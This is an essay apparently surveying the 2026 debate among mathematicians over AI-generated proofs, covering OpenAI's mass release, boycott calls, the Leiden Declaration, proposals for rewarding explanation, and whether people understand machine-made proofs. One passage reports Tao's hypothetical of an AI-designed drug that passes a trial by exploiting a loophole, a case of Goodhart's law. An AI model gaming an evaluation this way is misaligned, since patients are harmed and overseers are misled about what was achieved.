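| Let existing nonprofits distribute funding | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, with details to come |

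The statistics on attempts help readers judge what a model can do. A company that publishes 372 solutions has solved about three in four problems if it tried 500, but fewer than one in fifty if it tried 20,000. Tao had complained in August that companies kept quiet about their failures, so OpenAI made some progress here. But AGMAI asked about failures on problems of *comparable difficulty*, because a company could raise its success rate by adding easy problems.

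Only ten of the 372 results come with a summary of the reasoning. Readers of the other 362 papers get less help seeing where an idea came from, which is much of what people hoped to learn from the proofs. The compute estimates are also hard to use. Three hours of ChatGPT Pro gives a subscriber some sense of the scale, but it isn't a dollar cost, and an average can hide a few very expensive results.

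OpenAI followed the advice most closely where it could generate the material itself, as with the Lean proofs and the estimates, and least closely where it would have had to give something up, such as its testing or its control of the repository. Whether the funding follows the advice depends partly on who chooses which results get a workshop, which OpenAI hadn't said as of October 6. If OpenAI chooses, it has a reason to pick the results that make its model look best.

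Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University also complained about credit. He said that one of OpenAI's results, on sphere packing, relied on a 2016 paper of his, according to Scientific American reporting cited in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*. Miller accused the company of "running roughshod" over earlier work. OpenAI replied that it would make updates in line with standard academic practice. AGMAI wanted companies to look for this kind of omission before publishing. If companies only correct omissions afterwards, the people whose work was left out have to find them.

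### The call to stop working with OpenAI

On October 7, the day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians "to discontinue their work with OpenAI". Tao reposted the association's statement on his blog that day, two days before his lecture. He has published guest essays with quite different opinions, and his Math 2.0 relies on AI tools, so the repost doesn't mean he supports a boycott.

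AHM (2026) objects that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work, and that OpenAI showed "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" by ignoring the advisory group's opening request. The association also rejects the claim that the release advances mathematics, and says that publishing more than 700 files at once demonstrates power rather than scholarship.

Some of this is overstated. Mathematicians had asked for answers to many open problems, and Erdős even offered money for some of them. OpenAI did ignore the request to stop testing, but AGMAI also told labs to release significant results as soon as possible, which OpenAI could hardly have done while withholding its solutions. The word "total" is also wrong, because OpenAI adopted parts of the other advice.

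The complaint about scale is much harder to answer. Referees already struggled to keep up, and no group of specialists could give each of 700 files the attention a paper normally gets. Nothing except perhaps the advice to hurry forced OpenAI to publish so many on one day, and it could have agreed a schedule with the people who would have to read them.

The association's statement is about OpenAI only. It doesn't ask anyone to stop using language models, or to end work with Anthropic or Google.

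### The Leiden Declaration's conditions

Four months earlier, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) had set conditions for working with any company. It grew out of a September 2025 conference of about 60 people at Leiden University, and a working group of 16 spent the next eight months on it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

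Alper and colleagues anticipated much of what happened in the fall. They warned that companies were announcing results in press releases "on market timelines", before anyone could evaluate them, and playing down the human work behind them. They also feared that people would choose research questions because machines could handle them rather than because experts thought they mattered.

The declaration calls on mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take sole responsibility for correctness and look hard for sources that an AI system may have left out. It says they should consider whether a small or non-proprietary system would be enough, and whether keeping to their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". It recommends that they enter outside partnerships only with organizations that respect those values. It also recommends that universities and professional societies help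 with legal representation, because a single researcher negotiating with a technology company is at a great disadvantage. Finally, it calls for public computing facilities and for public laboratories that are financially independent of industry.

The declaration gives a reason for refusing to help AI companies. Alper and colleagues say that the companies train general-purpose models on machine-checked mathematics and sell some of those models for uses that raise grave concerns, including warfare and mass surveillance. Anyone who accepts this might refuse to help even if every paper the companies published were well written and fully cited.

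This argument depends on whether training on mathematics makes a model better at other things, which Alper and colleagues describe as an assumption that companies make. If the assumption is wrong, mathematicians contribute little to the uses they object to. Even if it is right and their work does contribute, a company could still train on mathematics that is already published. That is partly why the declaration asks for authors to have the right to keep their work out of training data.

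### "Slow Maths" and the race that mathematicians started

Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, puts much of the blame on mathematicians. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026) recalls that mathematicians made heroes of colleagues for their technical prowess and the number of papers they placed in prestigious journals. They gave more and larger prizes to a small number of people, and were amused, "or even flattered", when a foundation put a dollar prize on a short list of problems. The essay appeared on November 3, but the editors received it on September 29, so it isn't a response to Tao's lecture or to the October 6 release.

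Gallagher compares AI to doping. Mathematicians first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography or rephrase a paragraph, then to do the calculation, and later to work out which calculation to do. Now someone can set hundreds or thousands of agents to work on a problem that a doctoral student or a colleague is already studying. Gallagher also complains that nobody addresses the ecological impact.

The remedy is "slow maths", named after slow food. Mathematicians would take time to explore tangents, write and explain. They would agree to stop racing to publish. They would value the idea that leads to a result, and the proofreading and rewriting that follow it, as much as the technique that completes the proof.

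On this account, a halt by the companies would not solve the real problem, because mathematicians would still be racing each other and anyone with access to a good model would have a reason to use it. But Gallagher's proposal has a similar difficulty, since a department that stops counting papers may lose out to one that doesn't. That is why Gallagher says mathematicians have to decide collectively.

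A reader who signs as billjr objects that the doping comparison makes mathematics sound like marathon running, which is a hobby for most people. Mathematicians have told governments for decades that their progress helps the rest of science. If they now prefer to go slowly while other scientists are excited about AI, funding agencies may lose interest, leaving less money for the young people whom slow maths is supposed to protect. Billjr agrees with Gallagher about valuing ideas and doesn't want to reward people for papers they merely prompted. The two disagree more about whether to give up the tools than about what departments should reward.

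### Whether a halt would achieve anything

If OpenAI stopped, Anthropic could carry on. The two already compete. According to Sam Altman, OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote in a post that Mills quotes. This is presumably why AGMAI addressed its request to every such lab, but it can't enforce the request.

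A lasting halt is even less likely because some results are cheap to produce. The Navier–Stokes result cost millions of dollars, which only a few organizations could spend, but the October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Once OpenAI sells a model that can produce such results, its subscribers will be able to try whatever problems they like.

A temporary halt could still be useful. AGMAI objects to tests on models that the wider scientific community can't use, so its request would stop applying to each model once it became available. The company would have no head start, because a doctoral student working on an open problem would get the new model on or about the same day as the company's own researchers.

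OpenAI's wish to release the model responsibly is a good reason to test it on hard mathematics, but the problems don't have to be open. A company could learn a lot from problems like First Proof's, which mathematicians have solved in private, without taking a problem away from anybody. However, First Proof's second batch had only ten problems, and no such test can show whether a model can solve a problem that no person has solved. AGMAI's request also covers advanced problems in general, so this compromise wouldn't fully meet it.

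### Whether a boycott gives up influence

On September 22, Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist and one of AGMAI's nine members, argued for talking to the companies. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), he complains of "abject levels of scholarship" in their recent releases. But he asks how mathematicians could keep complaining if they refused to answer a company that asked how to do better. A refusal would also let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch Luddites. Hairer had also signed the Fields Medalists' declaration, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by then, so he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to act on it.

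He acknowledges that the group's nine members aren't a representative sample of mathematicians and that the companies can ignore their advice. He also expects the companies to spin whatever the group says.

The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi replied under the post that AI companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been "interested in the slightest". He thought mathematicians would do better to organize themselves.

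Events two weeks later gave each of them some support. OpenAI published information about attempts and computing that it might otherwise have kept private, and promised to look for an independent repository. It also rejected the group's main request and could tell the public that it had consulted the group, much as Hairer had feared. Nobody can say how much of this OpenAI would have done without the advice. A boycott might have produced less, or embarrassed the company into doing more.

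Other mathematicians have since sided with Hairer. On October 22 and 23, thirty-two of them met at Harvard and called for "sustained partnerships" among universities, companies and government agencies, with the mathematical community guiding the work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that the participants came from all three groups, so people with an interest in the partnerships helped recommend them.

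Boycotting one company would also mean giving up less than it first appears. Guillen distinguishes language models as a technology from the products and plans of the large companies, and sees a possible alternative in open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Someone could follow the association's advice and still use those. A ban on the technology itself would be much harder to defend. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor step in a paper but not the main theorem. But Idrissi is also extremely concerned about AI's environmental, economic and political consequences, so finding the models useful doesn't settle whether to do business with the companies.

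### What the public might want

András Juhász of Oxford thinks many recent statements confuse mathematicians' fears for their jobs with the purpose of their research, and says he shares those fears. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), posted on October 24, he argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not for keeping problems unsolved just so mathematicians can keep working as they are used to. He wants everyone to know and understand more mathematics, whether people or machines make the discoveries.

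This is a strong objection to leaving problems unsolved for mathematicians' sake, but a weaker one to a temporary halt, which would only delay some answers. For most theorems in pure mathematics, a delay of a few months would not harm the public. But even a short delay could be expensive when an answer has an urgent use, such as revealing a flaw in a code that protects bank accounts.

Juhász's goal also supports most of AGMAI's rules for publication. A badly written proof with missing citations adds less to public understanding than a clear one, and the company that produced it is well placed to pay for improving it.

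## The view that mathematicians should reorganise around plentiful proofs

Even if AI companies followed all of AGMAI's publishing rules, mathematicians would have more correct proofs than they could read. Tao ended the Caltech lecture with ideas about what to do with them. He wants AI tools to sustain both the mathematical community and the role of mathematical understanding in "advancing and aligning" real-world applications.

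Other mathematicians had been making related proposals since early September. Under most of them, mathematicians would spend less time racing to prove results and more time explaining, choosing questions and organizing what is already known. The hardest part is deciding what to reward, because whatever replaces being first to prove a result could stop being a good measure in the same way.

### What Tao would use AI for

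文婷 (2026) reports in *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至*, a Chinese account of the slides, that the SAIR Foundation, which Tao helped to found, will soon release open mathematical models. They are meant first for everyday research tasks, such as following a difficult argument, checking citations, exploring examples, writing code and formalizing proofs. Someone who uses AI this way has already chosen a question and wants to understand the answer, whereas a company that sets 10,000 agents on a famous problem may only want it solved.

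Tao already works somewhat like this. According to Harvard FAS, he said at Harvard in November that he uses AI for most of his coding and literature searches but does the mathematics himself. He also suggested using AI to summarize existing arguments. Summaries could help with the backlog of unread proofs, since a specialist with a reliable two-page account of each new result could choose which papers to study in full. They would help less if people read only the summaries.

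Tao uses an imaginary cancer drug to argue that understanding matters in applications. You ask an advanced AI system for a treatment that will pass a phase III trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. It gives you a mixture of unfamiliar chemicals. A model predicts that the mixture kills cancer cells, Lean verifies the mathematics, and the trial succeeds. But nobody knows how the system found the mixture, or whether it is a cure or exploits a loophole in the trial. Tao suggests that before being injected, you would want at least one cancer specialist to understand how the drug works, or one mathematician to follow the reasoning behind the model.

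Many patients would probably take the drug anyway. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. But nobody had designed aspirin to pass a trial. A system that optimizes for passing one is more likely to run into Goodhart's law, for example by finding a drug that helps patients for the two years of the trial and harms them in the third. Someone who understood the mechanism might predict the harm. A longer trial would also reveal it, but by then more patients would have taken the drug.

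Tao ended the lecture by calling imagination the main bottleneck. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics dated November 27, takes up this point and builds explicitly on Math 2.0. Tao's claim is rather vague on its own, but he has at least one concrete idea that would have been impractical before AI.

### One method on a thousand problems

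Tao told the Harvard audience that mathematicians have been like doctors who can only study one case at a time. With AI they could "apply a single method to a thousand problems and see which actions work", as a drug trial does with a thousand patients. He joked that doing this now would take a thousand graduate students. In a 2024 conversation hosted by OpenAI, he had already said that mathematicians spend months on one problem before moving on to the next, but might soon scan hundreds or thousands at once.

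Here is how such a trial might work with a real method. To prove that something exists, you can sometimes choose one at random and show that it has some chance of being what you want. Suppose six people are at a party, and you want to color the link between each pair red or blue so that no four people have all their links the same color. Toss a coin for each link. Six people include 15 groups of four, and each group has six links, so the chance that a particular group ends up all one color is 2/64, or 1/32. On average, then, the number of single-colored groups is

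$$15 \times \tfrac{1}{32} = \tfrac{15}{32} < 1.$$

Because the average is below 1, at least one coloring has no such group. With seven people there are 35 groups and the average rises to 35/32, so the argument no longer works, even though such colorings exist for up to 17 people.

Suppose researchers list 1,000 open problems about whether something exists. They run an AI system on each problem twice with the same computing budget, once requiring it to use random choice and once allowing any other method. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, the model can start the second run with no trace of the first, so the two runs on each problem can be compared directly. Lean checks the successful proofs. The researchers also record how close each partial result came to a solution, where the failed attempts broke down, and how much computing each run used.

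The table gives some invented results. It divides the problems by whether the things that could go wrong are mostly independent of one another.

| Things that could go wrong | Problems | Solved with random choice | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly independent | 500 | 200 | 90 |
| Closely connected | 500 | 40 | 110 |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 200 |

Random choice looks only slightly better overall, but it is more than twice as good on the first kind of problem and much worse on the second. A mathematician could use that pattern without reading any of the 240 proofs, and could then try to explain it. Paul Erdős and László Lovász found a real pattern like this by hand. Their lemma, published in 1975, makes the random argument work even when a huge number of things could go wrong, as long as each is unlikely enough and depends on only a few of the others. A trial might reveal similar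 conditions for methods that people understand less well.

The cost wouldn't be prohibitive. At $100 each, within the range Tao reported for First Proof, the 2,000 runs would cost $200,000.

The results would be harder to interpret. If a run fails, the method may be unsuitable, or the model may have applied it badly, in which case a better model could change the whole table. People's favorite methods have already failed on open problems, so a trial on those problems would make familiar methods look worse than they are. Adding solved problems would correct this, but their solutions are probably in the model's training data. Privately solved problems like First Proof's avoid both difficulties, but there are very few. And if many of the 1,000 problems are variations on each other, they provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate ones.

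Math 2.0 would not work if people reported only their successes, since 240 solved problems mean little without the 760 failures. According to 文婷, Tao used the lecture to call for more scientific evaluation that includes failures and computing costs.

A partial precedent came in 2025, when Tao and several colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on many problems. Duraisamy (2025) explains how it works in *Math breakthroughs, AI systems & the value of feedback*. A language model writes programs that generate candidate objects, such as functions or ways of packing shapes. A checker made for the problem scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. It occasionally matched or improved on known results. Tao and his colleagues applied one procedure to many problems, but it needed problems whose answers a program could score, and most of mathematics isn't like that.

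### Harder problems and bigger questions

A month before the lecture, in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) objected to the suggestion that "AI for mathematics" means asking AI to prove theorems. He said Tao's congress talk and a panel the next day both focused largely on how to adapt to theorem-proving systems and the companies behind them. Tao's October lecture partly answers this objection, since neither the thousand-problem trial nor the SAIR models are mainly about producing more theorems.

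Avigad compares the present upheaval with the earlier move to a more abstract style of mathematics. Richard Dedekind promoted that style in 1888, when he argued that it doesn't matter what numbers are, because anything that satisfies the right axioms will do. Some people hated it. As late as 1964 Carl Ludwig Siegel wrote that a book in the new style made him think of a pig rooting up a beautiful garden, and he feared that mathematics would perish by the end of the century. Students now learn the abstract methods as a matter of course. The comparison is reassuring about how people react to change, but less so about AI, because the mathematicians who introduced the abstract methods understood them and could teach them to others.

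In his October essay, Avigad advises mathematicians to solve harder problems and think bigger thoughts. The AI solutions he had seen all seemed to combine existing techniques, an observation he credits to Matthew Ballard, and he doubted that this approach would answer every interesting question. But he acknowledged that AI might soon come up with new insights. The advice to solve harder problems has already become less comforting, because by late November Brune and van Erven had listed the Riemann hypothesis, and the Navier–Stokes problem both with and without an outside force, among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

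His advice to think bigger has held up better. In 1853 Bernhard Riemann gave Carl Friedrich Gauss three possible topics for a lecture he had to give to qualify for a teaching position. Gauss reportedly picked the one for which Riemann was least prepared. The resulting lecture changed geometry by studying a space from the inside, without placing it in a larger one, and Albert Einstein needed this idea decades later for general relativity. Avigad and Ballard point out that no training reward could have measured the value of Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too spread out and took too long to arrive. Hiring committees can't wait sixty years either, so they will tend to overlook this kind of work if nobody can measure its value sooner, whether a person or a machine produces it.

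In their summary of October 21, Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to work across a much wider area than one specialty and to interpret large bodies of AI-produced work for everyone else. They also propose a "big cleanup" of the existing literature, in which mathematicians would use AI to find errors, gaps and obscure arguments, settle conflicting conventions, and spot results that people have rediscovered under different names.

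Correcting errors in old papers is one of the few proposals that would benefit from being done in bulk. If AI corrects 10,000 errors, people can rely on those papers more, even if nobody reads all the corrections. Somebody would still have to check that each correction matched what the author meant. A department that started counting corrections would soon receive many trivial ones.

Etingof and Gerovitch also describe a small research lab built around AI. A faculty member and several students discuss a problem while the students take notes. After the discussion, the faculty member asks an AI system to respond to the notes. Each student checks a different part of the response and explains it to the others, and the group writes up what it has learned in a shared document. This would be slower than letting the system run by itself, but Etingof and Gerovitch count the participants' growth as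 part of the lab's success.

The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a report on similar questions in October, though its announcement doesn't present it as a response to the lecture. According to the announcement, which Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, human expertise will remain essential for finding promising questions, supplying key ideas, judging whether AI-generated results are reliable, developing understanding and putting discoveries to use. The Academy's priorities include independent verification, access to AI, publication and research assessment.

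The word "essential" is optimistic. In his August post on Windows on Theory, Barak warned that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of "posing problems, writing exposition, or building theories" will be disappointed. Sahai thinks we probably can't imagine the ideas that future systems will produce. The Academy's view may be right in 2026 but no longer hold by 2030. Its attention to research assessment makes sense either way, because universities will keep choosing whom to hire and fund, and they now base those choices largely on theorems.

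### Why the first proof became the currency of careers

A first proof is easy to reward because it has an author and a date, and is either correct or not. A committee that can't follow the argument can still learn from a specialist that it solves an open problem. Sanderson thinks this clarity is a big reason why mathematicians measure progress by proofs.

In April, Bessis described the drawbacks of this convenience. He joked that among mathematicians "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative", and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. He quoted the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote in 1940 that "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds."

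Bessis's own career illustrates how solving a conjecture can bring more recognition than writing the definitions behind the solution. He thinks his most innovative paper is one he never submitted to a journal. Its value lay in a couple of definitions, which gave people a new language for an obscure part of algebra and eventually appeared in a 700-page book. He then used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and it was this result that permanently raised his standing. He calls the version of himself who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the one who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

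He also has a theorem whose proof he never wrote down. He thought of it on the morning of his last invited talk, after he had left academia to start a company, and added it to the bottom of his final slide. He hoped that a young mathematician would work out the details. But he had claimed the result by announcing it, so nobody else could get much credit for writing the proof. Rewarding people for being first can therefore leave a theorem without a written proof.

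Etingof and Gerovitch describe an "ownership culture" in which mathematicians compete for priority, enforce their claims through citations, and use their publication lists to turn those claims into jobs, prizes and reputations. They argue that this culture can't survive once language models do most of the hard work, because individual credit will mean much less. They think the change may even be healthy, since egos have caused a lot of conflict.

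Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) go further in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, arguing that the trouble started before AI, when mathematicians began to let publications, citations and awards define the worth of their work. They also warn against falling back on creativity, intuition or taste. In their view, anyone who values these abilities mainly because machines lack them is still judging people by how well they compete, and will be anxious again when machines improve.

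This is good advice for a mathematician wondering whether to carry on, but it doesn't help a department choose among 200 applicants for one job. Tao's questions about solved problems also apply to any new basis for credit the department might use. Could AI mass-produce it? Who would judge it? Would people who pursued it still come to understand more mathematics?

### Giving credit for a motivated explanation

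Sanderson proposed in September that mathematicians give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs of open problems have had. He uses the term for any work whose main purpose is to answer "how would you think of that?" Such work doesn't have to be for the public, and it may take years of training to appreciate. He admits that a cynic could call the proposal self-serving, since he makes his living by explaining mathematics, but adds that his income doesn't depend on academic credit.

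He defines a motivated explanation by contrast with a proof. A proof usually begins with definitions, while a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after presenting the problem it helps with. Every statement in a proof has to be correct, but an explanation can start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. An explanation should also show why a theorem is true, why it was the right theorem to look for, and how people use it.

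Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts by multiplying the primes on a list and adding 1, before you know why this helps. A motivated explanation could start from the problem of finding a number that none of the listed primes divides. If the list is 2, 3, 5 and 7, you might first try 8, but 2 divides it. A number that is one more than a multiple of 2 isn't divisible by 2, and the same holds for 3. To avoid all four primes at once, you can add 1 to a number that is a multiple of all of them, such as their product, 210, which gives 211. This way, you already know what problem the multiplication and the extra 1 are meant to solve.

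Sanderson cites Part IV of *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce more than two dozen fields, as an example of the work he would like to reward. Timothy Gowers estimated that editing the book took half his working time for about five years. He said that winning the Fields Medal had made him feel freer to do such things, and that he probably wouldn't have had the chance otherwise. If Sanderson's proposal succeeded, a mathematician without a medal could take on such a project and expect it to count toward a job.

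Tao's remarks suggest that AI cannot yet mass-produce motivated explanations. He said at Harvard that "AI still cannot write a good textbook", and his Caltech slides similarly describe AI as much weaker at tasks that are subjective or short of data. The October 6 release supports his view, as OpenAI promised better exposition next time and Dana Moshkovitz complained that nobody could read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without AI help.

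Her complaint also counts against Tao, because it implies that people could read it with AI help. Etingof and Gerovitch disclose that they used ChatGPT to improve how they explained their ideas, and their summary is clear. But writing a textbook is much harder than explaining one theorem. The author has to decide what to leave out of several hundred pages, and may not learn whether those decisions were right until a class has used the book. So Tao could be right about textbooks even if machines will soon explain single results in bulk. Current models can give a decent motivated explanation of Euclid's theorem, though they have many human ones to learn from. It would be a mistake to design a career system that assumes they can't learn to do the same for new theorems.

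Sanderson concedes that judging these explanations will always be partly subjective: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." He chose the word "motivated" over "lucid" because it is easier to check. For each new idea, a referee can ask whether it is clear where the idea came from. In the example above, the referee would ask this about the multiplication and the 1. Experts may not be the best judges, since a step can seem natural to someone who has used it for twenty years. Graduate students from neighboring fields might be better referees, and there are more of them.

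An explanation would be more closely tied to understanding than a proof is, because an explanation fails if readers learn nothing from it. But readers can feel that they could have discovered something when they couldn't have, and a writer who wants credit has a reason to produce that feeling. A good story about how someone might have found a proof can also be quite different from how the proof works.

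If AI learns to write good explanations, they will still be useful to readers, but, as with proofs, a hiring committee will no longer know whether the applicant understood the mathematics or just asked for an explanation of it. Brune and van Erven recommend giving higher status to people who digest and communicate AI-assisted results. That could get more explanations written, which is a good enough reason to do it, but it wouldn't help a department decide whom to hire.

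### Labeling problems that need more than an answer

Tao has also proposed an "analysis-required" label for problems, so that people could know in advance that a bare answer won't be enough. For the unit-distance problem, for instance, a mathematician might have asked for both the counterexample and an explanation of why the grid isn't the best arrangement.

This proposal is attractive because mathematicians could adopt it without changing how any department hires. Whoever poses a problem or maintains a list of problems can say what would count as finishing one. A company could still announce that it had found the answer, but it would have a harder time claiming that nothing remained to be done. Someone who later supplied the analysis would get credit for completing the problem rather than for tidying up.

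AI could write the analysis too, and an analysis is easier to pad than a proof, so someone would have to decide whether the analysis was good enough to earn the label. Finding experts to vouch for AI-generated proofs was already difficult for the database of Erdős problems, and judging an analysis would take at least as much work. The label would probably work best if reserved for problems that several people care about enough to read the submissions.

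### Hiring people by talking to them

Etingof and Gerovitch would have departments judge mathematicians more directly, relying much more on talks, interviews and long conversations when hiring. Recommendation letters would still matter, but their writers should know the candidate well. Committees would look for broad and deep knowledge, judgment, independent vision and the ability to communicate. They would value a theorem equally whether or not the author had a lot of help from AI, because they should "assess mathematicians, not the provenance of their theorems". A doctoral thesis wouldn't have to contain the first proof of anything, and its originality could lie in a question, a method or a connection between ideas.

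Questioning speakers after a talk holds up better against mass production than the other proposals. A speaker can prepare a talk with AI but has to answer the questions unaided, at least in person. Someone who has only memorized an explanation will usually struggle after two or three follow-up questions. The conversation also tests understanding more directly than a list of papers does.

The difficulty with interviews is the time they take. If a committee of three spends two hours with each of the 200 applicants, that takes 1,200 hours of its members' time, while seeing only ten takes 60. The committee will therefore see ten, and unless it finds another way to choose them, it will use their publication lists. Applicants will then have to compete for theorems just to reach the interview.

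Conversation also favors people who are confident, speak the committee's language fluently and already know well-connected mathematicians. A theorem can help someone who has none of these advantages. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and became famous within weeks. Before that, few committees would have invited him for a long conversation. Departments that stop using proofs as evidence will need another way for outsiders to get noticed.

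Riemann's lecture was a hiring test of roughly the kind that Etingof and Gerovitch want. Gauss could judge it on the spot, long before anyone could count its applications. But a committee without someone of Gauss's ability might well have turned Riemann down. When the lecture was first printed in 1868, Felix Klein was a young mathematician, and he remembered that much of it had seemed "dark and difficult to understand".

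## Does human understanding follow a machine-made proof?

Mathematicians can more easily decide what to reward once they know whether people come to understand machine-made proofs. By early December 2026, there was some evidence on this question. Two months had passed since OpenAI's October 6 release, nearly six weeks since AI systems refuted a well-known hypothesis about computing, and two weeks since a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

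### What each side predicts

People who value a proof for the understanding it gives mostly expect that understanding to come slowly, if at all. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay dated August 13, Collas (2026) describes correctness as the easier half of the work, which machines can now take over. The harder half is reading a proof, repairing it, teaching it and turning it into something others can build on, which Collas expects to take years. On September 3, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might appear "in a fashion that contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Gambhir (2026), in *Why are we even doing all this?*, a satire that Tao published on October 15, congratulates AI companies on removing any limit to the number of "factoids we can fail to understand".

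People who value a correct answer in itself don't need others to understand the proof quickly, since they can use the theorem in the meantime. Some of them expect quick understanding anyway. Boaz Barak thinks better abstractions will let people keep up, and Levent Alpöge, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, expected others to shorten his enormous argument almost immediately.

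Both predictions could come true, each for different results. A famous proof might be simplified in a week, while a hundred obscure ones go unread for years.

Events have already tested Tao's warning about Navier–Stokes. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports a November 20 proof that the equations can blow up even without an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who used AI heavily, computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Specialists had expected that this route might work. So the problem has kept producing advances since the September result, but it isn't clear that anyone needed to understand that result to make this one.

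### The October 6 release

OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published 722 papers on 372 of them, according to Leech and colleagues. That is a success rate of about 9%. By OpenAI's count, the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and settled special cases of another 27% (about 100). Ninety of the problems are on an AI-ranked list of the top 500 in mathematics.

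About 156 of the results (42%) came with complete Lean proofs. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Together these make up fewer than one in twenty of the results. But a person or an AI system has to check a proof carefully to find a mistake, so a low count after four days could mean either that the papers were sound or that few people had read far into them.

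The result that specialists digested fastest concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* above 1, you can define it by a sum over all whole numbers or by a product over all primes:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and found that the places where it equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that the real part of these zeros is always 1/2.

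In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none of the zeros in question has a real part below 1/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from its predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, the model's theorem limits the error in the predicted count to about 10²¹, while the hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

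Frank Calegari posted a short digest of this and other results on October 8. He called the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. On October 19, Tao posted a sketch of the proof of another major result in the release, that Siegel zeros don't exist. These are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of relatives of the zeta function. The 199-page paper may have been easier than most to relate to earlier work, because it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

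Other papers in the release will be harder to understand one at a time. One proves that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long, but it depends on two other new results in the same release, which nobody had confirmed by October 10. To understand it from the beginning, a reader has to read all three papers. Four other papers in the release also cite the zeta-function theorem, so its citation count would include citations by the machine that proved it.

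Specialists have disagreed about how readable the papers are, probably because they read different ones. Roman Sauer learned a new use for a favorite trick within a day or so, while Dana Moshkovitz thought nobody could read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without AI help. In *oai-math-revised*, an October 24 guest post on Tao's blog, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) wrote more mildly that the papers can be difficult to understand and their citations incomplete.

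A volunteer project aims to rewrite the papers. It keeps the revised versions in a public repository and welcomes students, professors and enthusiasts. It also asks specialists to review rewrites in their fields, since a badly informed rewrite could make a proof worse. The project's announcement came 18 days after the release and listed no finished revisions. Volunteers can now fix a confusing lemma without writing a whole paper, which may attract people who would otherwise not contribute. But volunteers choose what to work on, and few may choose the papers that most need explaining.

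### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had relied on for over twenty years. The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. You have *n* statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three of them, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". You have to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Much faster methods exist, but before October the time they needed in the worst cases still grew exponentially.

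The hypothesis said that this was unavoidable. More exactly, it said that there is some fixed number *c* above zero for which every method needs at least

$$2^{cn}$$

steps on some puzzles with *n* statements. To refute it, you have to show that you can get below this bound for every such *c*, however small, once *n* is large enough. For example, with 10,000 statements and *c* = 0.1, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. A method that needed only 2 to the power √*n*, to take an invented example, would use 2¹⁰⁰. That is an enormous improvement and still hopeless on any computer, which is why the refutation leaves the question of P versus NP open. A positive answer to that question would require a method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

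Anthropic separately posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. It says that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm on October 16 without human input. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's version came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

This is the best evidence so far that people can understand a machine-made proof quickly. Several things probably helped. Many researchers had an immediate reason to study the argument because their own results assumed the hypothesis. Because there was a Lean proof, they didn't have to wonder whether the result was true. And the core of a refutation like this is an algorithm, which you can try by hand on a small puzzle.

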